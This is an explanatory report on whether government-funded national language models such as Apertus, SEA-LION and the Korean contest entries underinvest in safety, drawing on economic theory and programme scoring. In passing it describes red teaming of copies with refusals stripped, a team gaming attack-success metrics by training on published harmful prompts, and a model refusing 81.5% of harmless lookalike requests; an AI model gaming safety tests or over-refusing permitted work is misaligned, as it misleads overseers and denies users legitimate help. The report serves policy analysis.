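# Do state-funded national AI models underinvest in safety?

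## What national models are and what making them safe involves

A national model, or sovereign model, is a language model that a government pays for, wholly or partly, to have a domestic alternative to foreign models. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can then answer questions, translate and write code. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the strongest ones. Since late 2022, the governments of dozens of other countries have backed their own, including France, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, India, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland.

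Such a model also needs safety work: filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, testing it, attacking it to find weaknesses, adding safeguards once people use it, and fixing it after release. This work draws on the same staff, processors and time as the rest of the project. Whether governments leave too little for it depends a good deal on the standard of comparison.

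### Why governments pay

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* names four motives: security, the economy, culture and autonomy.

Governments most often give language as their reason for building national models, according to *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024). Singapore's SEA-LION models, for instance, cover 11 Southeast Asian languages. Culture is a related reason. In 2023, Taiwan's national academy released a test model that gave the date of China's National Day when users asked about Taiwan's. Training data from China probably made such mistakes worse.

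Dependence on foreign suppliers has since become a more pressing worry. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main reaction abroad as alarm at an American "kill switch" after the US government blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) says more countries now train models without building on foreign ones because of the same fear of being cut off.

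Countries also build national models to support industry and gain prestige. South Korea wants to be one of the top three AI powers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), written partly by people who led the Singaporean and Swiss projects, argues that even a model far from the world's best can give a country standing and bargaining power in its region. The Swiss project began because researchers wanted to find out whether the country's new public supercomputer, Alps, with 11,000 processors, could handle this kind of work.

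None of these motives is to prevent misuse of the model. The Swiss team comes closest because it wanted to show that responsible development is possible, but by that it mainly meant openness, public values and respect for data owners. These projects therefore tend to treat safety as a requirement the model must meet, and rarely as a reason to build it.

### Four forms of support

Governments support models with computing time, cash grants, equity and laboratories of their own.

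Supercomputer owners find computing time the easiest form of support to give. The French state owns the Jean Zay machine near Paris, on which the American company Hugging Face and others trained BLOOM, an early multilingual model. Cash grants vary widely. Chavez lists about $52 million for SEA-LION, $15 million for the Dutch GPT-NL, $7.4 million for Taiwan's TAIDE and about $560,000 from the Swedish government for GPT-SW3. With equity, the state helps finance a company and leaves it to build the model. France and Germany backed funding rounds for Mistral and Aleph Alpha in 2023, and Canada led one for Cohere. Abu Dhabi instead runs a laboratory, the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models.

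The form of state support affects what safety work a team can do. A team can use free processor time for safety training and automated tests, but not to pay a Khmer speaker to write attacks in Khmer. A cash grant can cover that if its terms allow it. A state laboratory already has salaried staff. If the state buys an equity stake, the company's managers decide how to spend the money.

Many projects combine several forms of state backing, so CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) accepts quite different kinds, including appropriations, investment by state companies, dedicated computing, and operation by a publicly funded institution. A minister's endorsement does not count. If a model project discloses its budget, the public contribution must be at least $250,000, which is a low threshold.

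### How many there are, and the main cases

As of January 2026 the Index held 50 language-model projects. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, reports that 40 of them disclose how they build their models. Seventeen train a model from scratch, 19 start from an existing model (a base model), and 4 do both. Forty-three of the 50 have published their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, in some form or announced that they will. Only three are clearly closed. Once weights are open, anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall them.

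By June 2026, CNAS was tracking about 63 model projects, 21 of them built from scratch. That is a third, but a CNAS commentary from August gives the share as about 40%, so the proportion is approximate. The models built from scratch are mostly small. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (weights), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

| Model | Country | Funder | Developer | Starting point |
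|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | France | French state (computing time) | Hugging Face and the BigScience research collaboration | From scratch |
| Lucie | France | French state (computing time and grant) | Linagora, a software company, with the OpenLLM-France community | From scratch |
| Falcon | UAE | Abu Dhabi government | Technology Innovation Institute | From scratch |
| K2-Think | UAE | Abu Dhabi government and G42 | MBZUAI, a university, and G42, a company | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba, China) |
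| A.X K1 | South Korea | Science ministry (grants) and SK Telecom | Consortium led by SK Telecom | From scratch |
| Sarvam and Param2 | India | Indian government, with private capital in Sarvam's case | Sarvam AI, a company; BharatGen, a university-led consortium | From scratch |
| Fugaku-LLM | Japan | Japanese government (computing time) | Universities, the RIKEN institute and companies including Fujitsu | From scratch |
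| SEA-LION | Singapore | Singapore government | AI Singapore, a national programme | First version from scratch; later ones on Llama, Gemma and other bases |
| TAIDE | Taiwan | Taiwanese government | Public research teams | Llama 2 and Llama 3 (Meta, US) |
| Apertus | Switzerland | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (computing grant) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre | From scratch |

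Several of these models are only partly state-funded. The Korean teams are companies, or consortia led by companies, that receive processors and data from the state in a national competition. A.X K1 depended less on the state, since SK Telecom obtained its own processors and its state grants came through the programme's data track. Sarvam AI and Linagora are also companies. Where a company pays much of the cost, a small safety budget may reflect its own choices as much as the government's. The counts above exclude BLOOM because it appeared before December 2022, when the Index begins.

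### From data to release

Apertus is a convenient model to follow from start to finish, because its team publishes the data, the recipes and much of the testing.

The work begins with collecting and filtering text. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Swiss team gathered 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages for the first version of its model. The team filtered out toxic passages, personal information and pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied the opt-outs to older copies of the web too. Data engineers use programs to do the filtering, but someone first has to decide what to remove, and the team found that defining and refining those policies took a lot of time. A team that starts from a base model skips most of this work but inherits whatever filtering the original developer did. It usually can't check that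 filtering, because most developers of open-weight models do not fully disclose their data.

The next stage is pretraining, the first large run on text, where processors are the main expense. Lu and colleagues put the 70-billion-parameter Apertus at about 6 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour). There is little safety work at this stage. The Swiss team did alter the training objective so that the model would not memorise documents word for word, which protects privacy and copyright but does not address dangerous requests. Adapting a base model takes far less computing. A SEA-LION model of the same size, built on Llama, took about 76,000 GPU-hours, roughly an eightieth as many. But further training can also weaken the safeguards that came with the base model, so part of the saving may have to go into restoring them.

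Post-training is all the training after that first run, and it teaches a model to follow instructions and to refuse. It starts with example conversations. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second version of Apertus was trained on 3.7 million of them, of which about 16,000, or 0.4%, were refusals. The developers left most of the safety training to later stages. In the first of these, the model produces several answers to a prompt, another model scores them, and training pushes the model towards the better answers. Only some of these prompts are about safety. The final stage uses 8,354 prompts on sensitive matters. A judge model criticises each answer against a published charter of principles, and training then moves the model towards the answer it would have given if it had seen that criticism.

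The charter stage took only 256 GPU-hours (two hours on 128 GPUs), while the main training stages of the same 8-billion-parameter model took about 225,000. The judge was a model from Alibaba, so the team did not need human annotators. People still had to choose the prompts, rewrite the judge's instructions by hand over successive runs and compare alternatives, and GPU-hours don't measure that work.

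Training also made the smaller model less useful. On a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it refused 3.6% after the example conversations and 81.5% at the end. Some of those requests deserve a refusal, so the trend is more informative than the final figure, but a team under pressure to ship a helpful product has a reason to hold back on this training. Concern about capability also led the team to release the 70-billion-parameter model without the charter stage, because early runs seemed to damage its mathematics. The team later traced the fault to a mismatched software setting. The larger model still scored higher than the smaller one on following the charter, thanks to the earlier stages.

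Safety evaluation then measures the result. In much of this testing, a program automatically sends the model a fixed set of harmful prompts, and a second model judges the answers. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. These test sets already exist for English, but someone may have to write them for a national language. Lu and colleagues report that the SEA-LION team had no good evaluation data of any kind for Lao or Khmer and had to build its own benchmark. Localising tests takes extensive human expertise. Machine judges do little to solve this, because someone must first check that the judge understands the language. National models need more of this work than most others, since they are often built to serve a neglected language.

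Red teaming is less mechanical: people or programs deliberately try to make the model behave harmfully, to find weaknesses before others do. It takes specialists in security, weapons or child protection as well as speakers of each language, and Lu and colleagues count it among the skills that are scarce worldwide. Xu and colleagues had every release candidate tested by hand in five languages, and the tests could stop the release. For the most serious misuses, they also tested copies with the refusals removed, because anyone who downloads open weights can remove them. Three outside bodies received early access: a security company and two government bodies, the Swiss defence department's cyber campus and the federal laboratory at Spiez, which examined chemical, biological and nuclear risks. A state can thus supply expert testers who don't appear in the model's budget, an advantage few private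 developers of this size can have.

At release, the team decides whether to publish the model and on what terms. To download Apertus, users go through a page that records their consent to a policy and lets the team send updates to deployers. A developer that hosts its own model can also filter requests, keep logs and block abusers, which takes engineers and money for as long as the service runs. With open weights, most of those duties pass to whoever installs the model.

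Developers continue to fix models after release. Users of the first Apertus complained that its responses deteriorated in long conversations, so the team tested for the problem in the next version. But copies of the old weights stay in circulation, and only users who choose to install a fix get it. Lu and colleagues advise governments to plan for periodic upgrades, since commercial developers replace their models within months to about a year.

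### Three yardsticks for underinvestment

A project can underinvest in safety in three separate senses:

1. It spends less on safety than private developers of similar models do.
2. It gives safety a small share of its own budget.
3. It spends less than the model's risks warrant.

The peer comparison should be between developers of models similar in size and ability. It would be unreasonable to expect the team behind a 7-billion-parameter model for regional languages to do as much red-teaming as OpenAI does for its newest system. The team's peers are private companies that publish open models of about the same strength. But if those companies do little safety work, a national team can match them and still do little.

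Safety's share of a budget depends heavily on what else the budget covers. Suppose two teams each spend $1 million on the same safety work. If one trains a model from scratch for $50 million and the other adapts a base model for $5 million, the first devotes 2% to safety and the second 20%. The share also depends on which stages of development are counted. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computing of the final training run, so counting only that run and not the experiments can make safety's share look up to four times larger. If the state supplies processors for free, the share also depends on whether their value is included.

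Risk is the measure that matters most to the public and the hardest to apply, because it requires judging what the model would let people do. Apertus shows how this measure can give a different result from the budget share. The charter stage took about a tenth of one percent of the smaller model's main training compute. Yet when the team asked the stripped copies for weapon recipes, the answers looked realistic but lacked what a person would need to build anything at home, and added nothing to what is on the web. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against misuse is the models' limited capability. That is the developers' own assessment, and it covers only the cases they tried. If it is right, spending much more on refusal training would have added little protection against weapons misuse.

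The same model can do worse on a different harm. Apertus warned users about dangerous health advice less consistently in Serbian, the low-resource language, than in the widely spoken languages the team tested. This risk falls on ordinary users who mean no harm, and limited capability makes it worse. Money for Serbian data and testers might well help.

A strong model can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a state-backed company builds a model close to the best in the world, publishes its weights, and spends as much on safety as its private rivals. It doesn't underinvest compared with them. But if those rivals keep their weights closed, they can still patch a weakness or cut off an abuser a year later. The state-backed company can't, so the same spending leaves more of the risk in place.

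## What economic theory predicts about publicly funded safety

A government that pays for a language model can't watch the team at work. It sees only the results, and some are much easier to see than others. Mathematics and coding scores are available as soon as training ends, while a gap in the safeguards may stay hidden. Economists have studied this kind of problem in teachers, salespeople and prison contractors. Their work gives reasons to expect that state-funded teams will do too little safety work, and also reasons to expect that they will do more than private firms.

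### Paying for what the funder can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard treatment of a principal who pays an agent to do several tasks, some of them harder to measure than others. One of its examples is a school that pays teachers by test scores. Critics expect teachers paid this way to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In a state-funded AI project, the government is the principal, the development team is the agent, and the tasks are capability and safety.

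Let t₁ be the team's effort on capability and t₂ its effort on safety. The government receives a benefit B(t₁, t₂), but it observes only two imperfect signals, x₁ = t₁ + ε₁ and x₂ = t₂ + ε₂. The ε terms are random errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂². For capability the variance is small, and for safety it is large. The government pays a fixed sum b, plus a₁ for each unit of x₁ and a₂ for each unit of x₂. In practice this "pay" may be processors, a further grant or a place in the next funding round. The team's payoff is then

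a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + b − C(t₁, t₂) − ½r(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²)

where C is the team's cost of effort and r is its dislike of risk. The last term is there because pay that depends on noisy measures is a gamble. The government's payoff is B minus what it pays out.

The team works on each task until one more unit of effort costs as much as it earns, so a₁ = C₁ and a₂ = C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are the marginal costs of the two kinds of effort. The tasks compete when more work on one raises the marginal cost of the other (C₁₂ > 0). That is a natural assumption for a team with one set of engineers and a deadline. Now suppose the government raises a₁ and leaves a₂ alone. The team does more capability work, which pushes the marginal cost of safety work above what safety work earns. The team therefore cuts safety until the two are equal again:

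change in t₂ = −(C₁₂ / C₂₂) × change in t₁

C₂₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of safety work rises as the team does more of it. Both terms in the fraction are positive, so safety effort falls even if nobody is lazy or indifferent to safety.

Some numbers help. Suppose the cost of effort is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂

The negative terms mean that the team values some work of both kinds for its own sake, and would do it without a bonus. Suppose also that the government can't measure safety at all, so a₂ = 0. The team's two conditions become t₁ + ½t₂ = 6 + a₁ and t₂ + ½t₁ = 6, which give these results:

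| Reward for capability (a₁) | Capability effort | Safety effort | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The team works harder as the reward rises, and safety still disappears.

Suppose the government measures capability perfectly and values it at 4 a unit. If capability were the only task, the best reward would be 4 a unit. If the government also values safety, which it can't measure, at 2 a unit, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a reward of 4 − (2 × ½) = 3, because each extra unit of capability effort displaces half a unit of safety effort. If safety is worth 8 a unit, the best reward for capability is zero, even though the government measures it perfectly. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed payment is best when the unmeasurable part of a job is essential and all effort comes from the same pool of time, even if the agent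 doesn't mind risk.

Underinvestment in safety therefore comes from strong rewards for measured capability, not from public funding itself. A grant of computing time with no performance targets leaves the team in the example at 4 and 4. A private company whose customers compare benchmark scores also faces strong rewards for measured capability. Among national programmes, the closest match to these conditions is a contest in which scores decide who keeps the state's support, as in South Korea.

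The result also reverses if the two kinds of work help each other. Engineers who have built tools for teaching a model to follow instructions can reuse them to teach refusals. To the extent that this lowers the cost of safety work, C₁₂ is negative and rewarding capability also increases safety. Both cases probably occur within one project. Refusal training can share tools with the rest of post-training, but a Lao-speaking tester's work does little to improve a model's mathematics score.

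An obvious remedy is to reward safety as well. In the example, paying 3 for each task produces 6 units of effort on both. But Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), describes two obstacles. First, if both tasks are essential and a team can freely move its time between them, the two rewards have to be equal, so both must be lower if safety is poorly measured. Second, a measure can be misaligned, meaning the agent can raise it without producing what the principal wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to students. A team that trains its model on a published set of harmful prompts would be doing much the same, and its attack success rate on that set would be a poor guide to how the model handles new attacks.

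### Races, near and far

Teams respond to one another as well as to their funder. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

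When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader sets its safety at 0.4. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop its safety below 0.2, which would also put its expected payoff below 0.2. It can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it lets the leader win, so it has nothing to gain by cutting safety further. In this example, halving the lead would also halve the leader's safety level.

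Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), as long as this is below 1. Here n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then cut the most corners, and if capability matters enough, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

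As an account of the world race, Armstrong and colleagues' model fits most national developers badly. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* puts the American and Chinese share of AI data-centre capacity at more than 90% and predicts that most states will never build frontier infrastructure on their own. In the model, only the winner can cause harm, so a developer with no chance of winning is harmless however careless it is. But a weak language model can still give a Serbian speaker bad health advice. The model also assumes a single prize, whereas dozens of national models exist side by side.

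Research on states that trail in a technology race supports the same conclusion. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. A trailing state that is not very capable holds off unless it catches up with the leader, while one that is closer to the leader and highly hostile cuts corners on safety. The paper is about security technologies and great powers, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy, but it suggests that most national teams are too far behind to take such risks to beat OpenAI or DeepSeek.

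Several domestic teams of similar strength that compete for one government's support may well be racing each other. Each has a lot to lose, and the government chooses how many rivals there are. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a recent result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. A government that splits a fixed budget among competing teams might see the same effect.

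There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-player race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied. The data did not support either of the two main preregistered hypotheses: that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful, and that attitudes to risk would predict their choices.

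In exploratory analysis, players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind and less often when they were ahead. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The opponent's previous move predicted choices much more consistently, with players tending to answer Unsafe with Unsafe. For national teams, this evidence gives more support to the worry that they will copy a rival's haste than to the worry that a team in last place will act out of desperation.

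Armstrong and colleagues also concluded from their 2013 model that teams take more risks when they know more about each other, which would count against public leaderboards. But Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The 2013 model is therefore not enough to conclude that publishing results makes a programme less safe.

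### What cheaper computing buys

It is not obvious whether cheaper processor time makes a model safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing and divide it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × (computing for performance)^β

safety: s = A × (computing for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, A and B are constants, and α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with computing. The important number is θ, which measures the "safety tax", the extra cost of making a system safe compared with an equally capable unsafe one. When θ is high, each gain in performance makes safety much harder to achieve, but when θ is negative, higher-performing systems are easier to make safe.

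Suppose computing becomes cheaper and a developer multiplies the amount it uses for both safety and performance by a factor of c. Safety then changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ), so it improves if θ is less than α/β and gets worse if θ is greater. For example, if α = β = 0.5, the threshold is 1. If the developer then uses four times as much computing for each purpose, performance doubles. With θ at 0.5, a 50% chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 59%. With θ at 1.5, it falls to about 41%, despite the extra computing used for safety.

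Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold holds when two identical developers compete and can change how they divide their computing. They solved the model numerically for many parameter values, so this is a robust pattern rather than a proven result.

Which side of the threshold a national model is on probably depends on the harm. The Swiss team judged that its models' limited capability was the main protection against misuse. Cheap computing would weaken that protection, so θ for weapons advice is likely to be high. For everyday advice in a neglected language, a more capable model may be safer, and θ could be below zero. A gift of processors could therefore make the same model safer for ordinary users and more useful to a bad actor.

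The effects of subsidising a single developer are less clear-cut. A very large subsidy makes its rivals practically unable to compete, so the developer no longer needs to race and can maintain a high level of safety. A government could perhaps do this for one national champion at home, but hardly in the world market. The result also assumes that the developer wants only to win, and it may not hold if performance is valuable in itself, as it is to a government that wants a top-ranked model.

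Smaller subsidies can do harm. Jensen and colleagues tested a subsidy that lets one developer pay half price. When the safety tax was fairly heavy, subsidizing the more productive developer was better than subsidizing the weaker one, and when it was heavier still, no subsidy was best. Subsidizing the weaker developer worked better only when the tax was light, and even then not in every version of the model. These results are mildly discouraging for state funding of a national developer, which is usually the weaker one.

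In one economic model of an AI race, a public team's greater concern for safety justified subsidising it only if the team thought safety was much harder to achieve than its rival did, and if only the winner of the race could cause a disaster. When the two developers' views on the difficulty of safety differed modestly, the subsidy often reduced safety because the rival cut corners to keep up.

The model leaves out people. A team that gets its processors free still needs cash to pay human testers, so a team with plenty of computing and little cash will probably favour the safety work that machines can do.

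### Prestige as a reward

Prestige can strongly reward capability even when the funding rules do not. Ministers and developers both gain it from things the public can see, such as a launch, a ranking or the claim to have built a model from scratch. AlgorithmWatch's *Large language models as attributes of statehood* makes the connection to national status in its title. An Advisor Perspectives column on Asia's sovereign AI push describes a Mongolian company whose selling point is that its model is "located within our borders". The company had some 20,000 daily users when ChatGPT had around 700 million a week, and the columnist doubted that it could become more than a symbol of national pride. If backers value a model mainly for national pride, its users' safety may have little effect on whether they consider it a success.

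Each source of prestige would limit safety work in a different way. If a government wants to announce a model at a summit, the date can't move, so delays in training leave less time for whatever comes last, which is usually testing. If it wants a high rank, engineers spend their time on the benchmarks that decide the ranking. If it wants an original model, money goes into pretraining, and the team has to build refusal behaviour from the beginning instead of inheriting some from a base model. These hypotheses about incentives would gain support if teams launched before finishing their safety tests, published capability scores months before any safety results, or had to withdraw a model soon after opening it to the public, as the developers of France's Lucie did.

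A scandal also damages prestige, so the same motive can produce caution, but only about failures that would make the news. A government has good reason to make sure that its model gets the national day right and doesn't insult the head of state, but less reason to worry about an elaborate attack that only a specialist would try. This motive would therefore lead to safety work that handles national sensitivities well and deliberate misuse poorly.

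### Why public funding might protect safety

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) makes the best-known case for public provision. It examines whether governments should run prisons themselves or hire contractors. No contract can specify every aspect of quality, so a contractor who finds a cheaper way to work within the contract keeps the whole saving and bears none of the loss in quality. A public employee needs the government's approval to make the same change, and the two bargain over the saving minus the loss in quality.

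Suppose that dropping a set of safety tests saves $100,000 and does $90,000 of harm, and that reorganising the work takes effort worth $15,000. The contractor gains $85,000 by dropping the tests and does so, although society loses $5,000. The employee could get at most half of the $10,000 left after subtracting the harm from the savings. That doesn't cover the effort, so the employee keeps the tests.

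In Hart and colleagues' model, the state employee also gains less from improving quality, and so puts less effort into it. For national AI models, this predicts that a state laboratory such as Abu Dhabi's will drop fewer safety tests than a subsidised company, but will also invent fewer new safeguards. The basic version of the model assumes that the politician wants what the public wants, but a minister who mainly wants a successful launch might approve dropping safety tests.

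Having no sales targets could also help. A company may do less refusal training to keep its customers, while a team on a fixed grant can accept losing some users. But business customers sometimes demand evidence of safety before they buy, and a team without customers doesn't face that demand.

Public accountability should matter most when a state builds a model itself, because voters can blame the government directly. If a subsidised company builds the model, a minister can blame the company. Accountability offers less protection, however, when the state itself is the threat. AlgorithmWatch reports fears that a model fluent in Romani, which no government funded, could help police eavesdrop on Roma people. A government that wanted to use a model this way would be unlikely to fund safeguards against it.

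Academic openness eases the measurement problem because when a university team publishes its weights, data and methods, outsiders can run their own tests and the funder learns more about work it could not otherwise see. In the multitask model, this reduces the error in measuring safety, which makes safety cheaper to reward. But universities also have a measurable task of their own, publishing papers, and a new training method is easier to publish than a month of routine testing in Lao.

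Finally, a government can assign testing to a separate organization. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when a principal has two agents who put in different amounts of effort, it should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure. The principal can then give the first agent strong incentives without drawing effort away from the tasks that are hard to measure. A shared public institute could test several national models, with staff who earn fixed salaries and have no stake in the launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the principal can divide the tasks freely. That is plausible for red teaming, but data filtering and refusal training are too closely tied to building the model for a separate organization to do them.

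### Observable predictions

If public funding crowds out safety, the evidence should look like this:

- Funding rules reward scores, size or originality, and give safety little weight.
- Teams that must compete for continued support do less safety work than teams with fixed grants.
- Safety work shrinks when rival teams are close together or a deadline is near.
- Launches coincide with summits or funding decisions, and safety results appear later or not at all.
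- Teams with free processors but little cash automate their safety tests and do little human red teaming, especially in smaller languages.
- National models have higher attack success rates than private open models of similar size and ability.

If public funding protects safety, one would expect the following instead:

- Teams publish at least as much safety testing as private developers of similar models.
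- State laboratories drop fewer tests than subsidised companies do.
- Governments or teams postpone launches when a model fails its safety tests.
- Public institutes test national models before release, and the developers fix what they find.
- Teams accept lower benchmark scores or fewer users in return for better safeguards.
- National models resist attacks at least as well as their private peers, including attacks that have nothing to do with national politics.

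## How Korea scores its national models

South Korea's programme is the closest real case to the contests in the economic models. The Ministry of Science and ICT supplies competing teams with processors and data, scores them roughly every six months and drops the weakest. In August 2026, after a losing team complained, the ministry published every team's marks. Estimated from these marks, the amount a team could have gained or lost through its safety results is small.

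### From five teams to two

*Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the ministry launched the programme in June 2025 to build models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones. The comparison is with models released in the previous six months, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026), so the teams have to keep improving to stay at the same percentage. News accounts of the programme mention no equivalent target for safety.

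The five original teams were LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the startup Upstage, Naver Cloud (part of the company behind Korea's main search engine) and NC AI, which grew out of a games company. The ministry planned to drop one team in the first round, in January 2026. It dropped two, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and opened an extra place, which went to the startup Motif Technologies. Motif was eliminated after one round, in August 2026.

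SK Telecom, Upstage and LG are now in the third stage, which runs until the end of January 2027. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in mid-February. Under the original plan, each finalist would have 1,000 graphics processors throughout 2027.

A team that finishes last loses the state's processors, and Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung has acknowledged that elimination also left companies with a stigma. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, this is a strong incentive to do well on whatever the ministry measures, so the choice of measures matters a great deal.

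*Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reports that the ministry revises its goals every six months and settles the criteria for each round in consultation with the competing teams. It announced the final draft for the second round and went ahead after nobody objected. This is a sensible way to avoid disputes about fairness, but it also lets teams argue against any condition that might eliminate them. There's no evidence that a team has argued against a safety condition, or that anyone has proposed one.

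### Originality is a gate

Digital Today reports that the ministry's combined scores put Naver Cloud in the top four with LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, high enough to survive the first round. The ministry excluded it anyway because its model did not meet the originality condition.

The dispute was about encoders, the components that turn images and sound into numbers a language model can process. Naver Cloud had used open-source video and audio encoders that other developers had trained. The encoders' licences allowed this, but the ministry required each team, at a minimum, to reset the weights of any open component and retrain them itself. Ryu said there should have been "concrete, demonstrable efforts" to do so, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Naver accepted the decision and chose not to compete for the extra place.

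The ministry judged originality from three perspectives, which it called technical, policy and ethical. The technical one covered the model's design, data and training. The policy one required that Korea be able to develop and run the model in any situation, without outside interference. The ethical one required teams to respect open-source licences and disclose what the model was based on. It did not cover safety, so a team could satisfy it with a model that explained how to make a nerve agent.

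Originality is therefore a pass-or-fail condition that good results elsewhere cannot offset. The ministry had ten outside experts check it by examining the teams' technical reports and training logs. In the second round, the experts again checked that each model met a minimum standard of originality. The published criteria include no pass-or-fail condition for safety in either round. Safety contributed to a score, and a team could make up for a poor safety result with a good one in mathematics.

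A safety gate would be harder to design than the originality rule. Whether a team reset its weights is fairly clear, though the Naver case depended on what counted as part of the model. For a safety gate, somebody has to decide how many harmful answers are too many. Still, the ministry accepted a good deal of controversy to enforce originality, removing one of the country's best-known developers and changing its own plan for the number of teams.

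The originality requirement also increases the safety work teams need to do, because they can't inherit refusals from a foreign base model. The ministry's rules give few points for that work.

### The second-round scorecard

The second round had a maximum of 100 points. Benchmarks accounted for 40, a panel of experts for 35 and users for 25. These are the marks that Kim reports from the ministry's release of 27 August:

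| Component | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Professional users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| General public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

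Artificial Analysis, a private company that compares models from around the world, combines nine tests into an index. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) lists the tests, which cover office work, banking tasks, coding, scientific programming, physics, difficult questions in science and other subjects, long documents, and factual accuracy. The accuracy test is the closest to safety because it also measures whether a model makes things up. None of the nine checks whether a model refuses a dangerous request. The ministry divided each team's index score by four to get the team's points, so Motif's 47.4 became 11.9.

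The benchmark from the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, is the only part of the scorecard with a safety test. Reports differ on how many areas it covers. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models*, based on a ministry document of 20 August, lists seven: mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction following. Kim's list, from the fuller release a week later, has eight because it separates "social safety" from "safety".

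Eight appears to be the right number of areas, because Upstage's total before conversion to the 15-point scale was 732.4. If NIA marks each area out of 100, seven areas could give no more than 700. The list of seven probably merged the two kinds of safety.

The same figures show that the areas do not all count equally. Upstage had the highest total before conversion, 732.4 to SK Telecom's 728.7, but SK Telecom led after it, 13.4 to 13.3. That can't happen if the ministry just adds up the area scores and rescales the total. With eight equal areas marked out of 100, both teams would have received about 13.7. All four teams scored lower than they would have under equal weighting, so the areas in which they did worse probably counted for more. The ministry's figures, as reported, don't show whether safety was one of those areas.

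### What a bad safety result would have cost

As an illustration, if the eight areas shared the 15 points equally, each would be worth 1.875 points, and "safety" and "social safety" together would be worth 3.75 points out of 100.

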